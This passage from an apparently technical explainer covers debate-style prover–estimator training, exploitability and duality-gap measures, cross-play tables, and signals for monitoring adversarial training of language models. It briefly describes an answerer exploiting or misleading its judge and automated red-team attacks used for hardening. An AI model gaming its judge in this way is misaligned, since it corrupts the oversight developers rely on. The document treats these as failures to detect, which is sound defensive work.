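1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
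2. The prover bets that this probability is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0), and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. A trusted program draws one combination at random and works out whether the main claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
4. The prover receives the round's weight × its bet × (result − the estimator's earlier probability), and the estimator loses the same amount.
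5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks a range and bets that 0.9 is too low, its expected gain is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

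The opposite bet also gains nothing. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't profit from the estimator's ignorance.

An honest prover faces a new difficulty, because an estimator could defeat a sound argument by doubting every step slightly. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A claim that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. A claim that most studies of a drug support it, when two thirds of them do, has ρ = 4. The weight in step 4 grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest prover's later gains outweigh its earlier losses. (A 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects.)

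### What the guarantee assumes about learning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, which is more than 95% when ε = 0.01. The result requires that the prover can answer its own subclaims and has a stable argument for almost every question.

The equilibrium has to be very precise. Each player must come within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best possible reward, where d is the number of times the prover breaks a claim down. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.00004, in a game whose payoffs can range from −1 to 1. Ordinary noise in reinforcement learning would hide differences that small.

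The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It builds one by gradient descent, but each step needs true answers that would take exponential time to compute, so nobody could run the procedure. The finished estimator would be a reasonable size, although each extra subclaim per round makes the bound on its size about eight times larger. The theorem does not address whether reinforcement learning can find such an estimator.

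Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every prover update, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response. They add that developers can use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if the prover often gives wrong answers. But a prover could also earn a high payoff because the estimator is badly trained, so developers would first have to test the estimator separately.

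### A test on small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover–estimator pairs on long reading-comprehension questions, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each role had its own weights. They updated the estimator every iteration, using the squared difference between its probabilities and verdicts from stronger models, which stood in for human judgment. They updated the prover every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty.

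Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's policy hardly changed. The larger models also showed no steady improvement. In an example from the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

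Guan and Hou call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale, and attribute it to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can learn. That is hard to accept given the limitations they list, any of which could prevent learning even in a game with good incentives. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and nothing in the training rewarded sensible subclaims. The stand-in judges' verdicts were noisy, and the prover's rewards had little to do with correctness.

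The training schedule is another reason for doubt. A run of 100 iterations that updates the prover every fifth iteration gives it only 20 updates, and the four-day 8B run gave it about 24. A KL penalty also kept the prover near its starting point, so it is no surprise that its policy barely changed. Since a prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit much, the results don't support the paper's statement that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

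The experiment does show that following the recommended order of updates isn't enough when the estimator can't learn the task. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator first, then freezing it while the prover learns, and then training both together. Developers could also build known errors into the frozen estimator, use subclaims that a program can check, and see whether the prover learns to find the errors. If a capable prover still failed after thousands of updates, the claim of a structural mismatch would be much more convincing.

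## Checking whether a run is healthy

If the answerer gets 40% of the current prober's questions wrong throughout a run, the two models may have reached an equilibrium, be cycling, be improving at the same rate, or have stopped learning. The error rate can't distinguish these cases because it measures the answerer only against the prober it faces at that moment.

Loss curves can also look similar whether training succeeds or fails. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) trained GANs on data arranged in a ring of eight clusters and deliberately made some runs fail. When training converged, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose until both levelled off. The curves looked similar when the generator collapsed onto a few clusters or training diverged. The diverging run had much lower average losses than the successful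 one.

### Exploitability and the duality gap

A better measure asks how much a new opponent could gain. Let V(p, q) be the error rate of answerer q on the probes of prober p, and let V\* be the error rate at equilibrium. Then

answerer's exploitability = [max over p′ of V(p′, q)] − V\*

prober's exploitability = V\* − [min over q′ of V(p, q′)]

The two add up to the duality gap. V\* cancels in the sum, so developers can estimate the gap without knowing the equilibrium. (Some papers call the sum NashConv and use "exploitability" for half of it, so figures from different papers may differ by a factor of two.)

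Just after the forgetful answerer has studied percentages, it gets 90% of leap-day questions wrong. If the current prober asks only about leap days, a new prober can't push the error rate above 90%, so it gains nothing over the current one. The answerer's exploitability is still 40 points, however, because the equilibrium error rate is 50%. Developers should therefore record the error rate a new prober reaches as well as its gain.

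That error rate is also the more useful figure for anyone deploying only the answerer. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, compared the full gap with its generator-only part. For one unregularised GAN, the generator-only part correlated at 0.88 with FID, the standard score for image quality, while the full gap correlated at only 0.32. They suspect that the discriminator was getting worse while the generator improved.

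### Training a new prober to estimate the worst case

Nobody can search every possible prober, so developers have to approximate the best response by training one:

1. Freeze a copy of the answerer.
2. Prepare several probers from different starting points, such as the current prober, an earlier checkpoint and the original base model with several random seeds.
3. Train each one against the frozen answerer for the same fixed number of updates.
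4. Have each write new probes on material it did not train on. Discard invalid probes and check the answers independently of the training judge where possible.
5. Pick the prober that causes the most errors and test it again on fresh probes. Record its error rate, its gain over the current prober and how many updates it needed.
6. Repeat at later checkpoints with the same budget.

The second test in step 5 corrects for luck in picking the best prober. If ten probers all have a true success rate of 20% and each writes 500 test probes, the best of them will appear to succeed about 23% of the time. Grnarova and colleagues similarly used one set of data to train the GAN, another to find the worst opponent and a third to measure the gap.

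In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) used this kind of search on games too large for an exact calculation. They froze each policy and trained ten new opponents per side for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the full run. Using the best opponent instead of the average one raised the estimated gap of their strongest policy in the card game Goofspiel from 0.093 to 0.168. A version trained without their method had an estimated gap of 0.356, although its results varied widely between runs. Head-to-head matches showed no difference between the two policies.

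### Why a low estimate can give false comfort

The estimate is only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. If a trained prober makes the answerer fail 30% of the time, the true worst case is at least 30%, apart from sampling and judging errors, but an untried prober might reach 60%. A larger budget may raise the estimate, so developers can compare only estimates made with equal budgets. Holeček and Lisý also check whether the new opponent does worse than the one the policy already had, which would mean the search had clearly failed.

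*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested how closely a learned opponent can measure an agent's exploitability. In two small games, the neural networks recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact value. In chess, the learned opponent learned to beat an agent saved after 50,000 training batches, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think it never found a first win against the later versions, so it had no reward to learn from. Its failure therefore doesn't show that those versions were safe.

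The search can also find a flaw in the scoring rather than a weakness in the answerer. In Go, the exploiter beat a strong agent because of how the computer counted dead stones at the end. Human players would have removed those stones and given the agent the win. A new prober may likewise win by exploiting the judge, so people should read its most successful probes before concluding that the answerer is weak.

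The starting point for each new opponent also matters, and Grnarova and colleagues saved time by starting from the current one. In their tests, the estimated gap approached zero when training converged and swung widely when the generator kept jumping between clusters. It was flat but above zero when a generator of handwritten digits kept producing a single digit.

Sidheekh and colleagues found that this shortcut could fail, because the estimate fell close to zero in collapsed and diverged runs as well as in successful ones. Training can stall where the gradients vanish even though a better strategy exists, and a copy of the stalled player stays there too. Adding random noise to the copy's parameters let it escape, and the estimate then stayed above zero in the failed runs.

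The noise they used was comparable to the spread of the network's weights, and that much would probably ruin a language model. Starting from a different model is safer. *NashPG* (2025) trains a newly initialised opponent for 10,000 updates at each checkpoint. The equivalent for a language model is to start from the base model. A prober that has collapsed onto percentage questions almost never writes a leap-day question, so extra training alone is unlikely to reveal what it is missing.

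Developers can test the search by giving a copy of the answerer a known weakness, such as by training it to get leap-day questions wrong. If the search doesn't find that weakness within its budget, a low failure estimate for the real answerer is little evidence that it rarely fails.

### Estimates for language models

Exploitability can be computed exactly only when the list of strategies is short. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a model a small payoff table, asks it to propose a strategy for each player, and computes the exploitability of the proposal. This measures how well the model solves the games it is given, not how exploitable its own answers to questions are.

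Other work treats preference training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better reply. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the duality gap for this game, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) measures it for tabular and neural policies. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves an upper bound on the gap, but one term in the bound grows with the square of the number of possible replies. With only 1,000 replies and a KL coefficient of 0.1, that term multiplies the policy's divergence from equilibrium by 20 million, so the bound is of little practical use for free text.

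*Steerable by Design* (2026) comes closest to the search described above. It tests methods for making a model's replies express a chosen concept. For each model, method and concept, a separate 3B attacker trains for 40 steps against the frozen model, writing 16 short suffixes per step meant to suppress the concept. The equal budgets make the methods comparable, but each attacker writes only 640 suffixes in training. If each suffix starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing a particular weakness, and training doesn't change that chance, the attacker has a 53% chance of missing the weakness.

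### Reading a cross-play table

Cross-play takes less compute because it needs no new training. Developers save checkpoints of both players and test every saved answerer on every saved prober's probes. In the three invented examples below, A1 to A3 are successive answerers, P1 to P3 are successive probers, and each entry is the answerer's error rate. The diagonal entries, which pair players from the same point in training, are 40% in all three examples.

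**Steady progress**

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| A2 | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| A3 | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The error rate decreases down each column, so later answerers do better against every prober. It increases along each row, so later probers also do better against every answerer. The error rate stays flat on the diagonal because the two improvements cancel.

**Cycling**

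| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| A2 | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| A3 | 70% | 10% | 40% |

Each prober beats the answerer just before it, and each answerer does well against the prober just before it. But A3 fails on 70% of the probes from P1, even though A2 handled them well. Every row and every column averages 40%, so neither model has made lasting progress.

**Stagnation**

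| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| A2 | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| A3 | 41% | 40% | 40% |

With 500 probes per entry, the standard error is about 2 points, so these differences are noise. The players have either converged or stopped learning, and cross-play can't distinguish the two, but training a new prober against A3 can. If the new prober soon raises the error rate to 65%, the old one had stalled. If several well-tested searches find almost nothing, convergence is more plausible.

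The corners farthest from the diagonal distinguish progress from cycling. In both tables, the newer player wins next to the diagonal, so a developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would see progress in both. Kenton and colleagues compared debaters that were at most 5% of the run apart, which could rule out fast cycles but not slow ones. If the cycle above repeated every three checkpoints and developers tested only every third one, the table would look like stagnation. Testing checkpoints at uneven intervals avoids this.

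A single rating for each checkpoint would hide the cycle, because all three answerers have the same average. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a tournament between 20 saved generators and 20 saved discriminators from one GAN run that summarizes each player's results as a win rate or a skill rating. Developers who use such ratings should also keep the full table of match results.

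Opponents that have forgotten old skills also distort cross-play results. In a toy problem from *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), discriminators that could still recognise old generators' samples gave more accurate ratings of the generators than matches within the original run did. A cross-play table should therefore include a few probers from outside the run.

A 20-by-20 table with 500 probes per entry needs 200,000 answers. If the probes don't depend on the answerer's replies, you can generate 10,000 of them once, 500 per prober, and give the same set to every answerer.

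### What to log

Cross-play and new probers are too expensive to run at every step. Developers can track six cheaper signals between these tests.

| Signal | Alarm | Likely failure | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward minus checked accuracy | The gap widens | The answerer exploits the judge or merely agrees with itself | Pause, inspect highly rewarded wrong answers, tighten the gate and go back to an earlier checkpoint |
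| Judge's acceptance rates on labelled right and wrong answers | The two rates move closer together | A player misleads the judge | Read the misjudged cases, then limit text length, add a rebuttal or replace the judge |
| Effective number of skills tested | It falls | Mode collapse | Reward neglected skills or add another answerer |
| Share of probes with both right and wrong attempts | It falls | Disengagement | If all attempts succeed, train the prober more; if all fail, check validity and then bring back easier probes |
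| Each side's KL divergence from its starting model | It stays near zero or jumps | A stalled player or an unstable update | If it stays near zero, check that rewards vary and updates are large enough; after a jump, go back and take smaller steps |
| Accuracy on probes from outside the loop | It falls while the training score holds | Forgetting, or overfitting to one prober | Train on older probes and add different probers |

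The reward gap can reveal a problem that accuracy on new questions doesn't show. In the leak experiments by Pu and colleagues, a low leak rate widened the gap, but accuracy fell only at much higher rates. Some gap is normal if the judge is lenient, so a change in the gap matters more than its size.

The same may hold for judge quality. Kenton and colleagues tested a weakened judge in a setup with an added rebuttal. Its verdicts were less correlated with the truth at the start than the standard judge's, but the correlation declined at about the same rate. The answerer still did almost as well, so they suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level.

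Tracking the two acceptance rates separately also helps identify the cause. If the judge accepts more wrong answers, that suggests the answerer has learned to mislead it, while if it accepts fewer right answers, that suggests the critic is the cause. A single measure such as MCC combines these changes, and it also shifts when the answerer simply becomes more accurate.

Developers should measure the variety of questions by the skills they test, because the wording measure that Dineen and colleagues tracked stayed flat while the questions lost their variety. They should measure drift from the previous checkpoint as well as from the starting model, because a model that circles may change a great deal between checkpoints while staying at a similar distance from where it started.

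Outside probes are most informative when they differ from the training data in more than wording. Wallace and colleagues sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one data set from each domain and kept all agentic coding tasks out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best case. However, attacks by the same prober can all miss the same weaknesses, so developers also need probes by people or unrelated models.

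With this many signals, false alarms are common. If each of six signals has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is about 95%. Developers can require an alarm at two successive checks before changing the run, unless the first alarm is severe.

### Stopping and choosing a checkpoint

Measuring several of these signals requires questions with known answers, even if the model's real task has none. Developers can have experts label a small set of questions that neither the model nor the adversary trains on. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious decline. The set should also include otherwise correct solutions with a deliberately inserted error, to test whether the judge still rejects persuasive wrong answers.

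The questions that experts can label are probably easier than the ones developers most need the answerer to handle. An answerer that does well on them may still fail on harder questions, but bad results are a strong reason to stop the run.

Developers who want to choose the best checkpoint should keep separate labelled sets for monitoring, selection and a final test. They should also replace the monitoring questions from time to time, since every change they make in response to those questions fits the run a little more closely to them. Selection introduces a bias of its own. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and developers test each on its own 300 questions, the highest score will be about 5 points too high. Using the same questions for all 20 reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Dineen and colleagues avoided it by reporting the final round instead of the best one.

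A reasonable stopping rule is to continue training while later answerers improve against old probers and on outside probes. When cross-play has stayed flat for several checks, developers train new probers against the latest answerer, which takes more compute. If a new prober finds many more mistakes, they add it to the run and resume training. If none does, even with double the search budget, they can stop. If developers confirm an alarm about the judge or the reward gap, they end the run sooner and choose from the checkpoints saved before the signal began to move.

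In one of Grnarova and colleagues' experiments, the duality gap of an unregularised GAN stayed small and steady until about 40,000 steps, then rose as the generator collapsed. A developer could have used the gap to decide to stop training between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, without looking at any generated samples.

To choose among the candidates, developers can first compare each answerer's highest error rate against any saved prober. In the steady-progress table, these rates are 70%, 55% and 40%, so A3 is the best choice. In the cycling table, all three are 70%, and no single checkpoint is a good choice. Serving A1, A2 and A3 at random would lower the error rate to 40% against every saved prober, but fixing the cycling and training again would be better.

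Developers should then test each of the best few candidates against newly trained probers with equal budgets. They should run the final labelled test only on the winner, and only once. If a poor result leads them to try another checkpoint, that test has become part of the selection, and they need new questions for the next final test.
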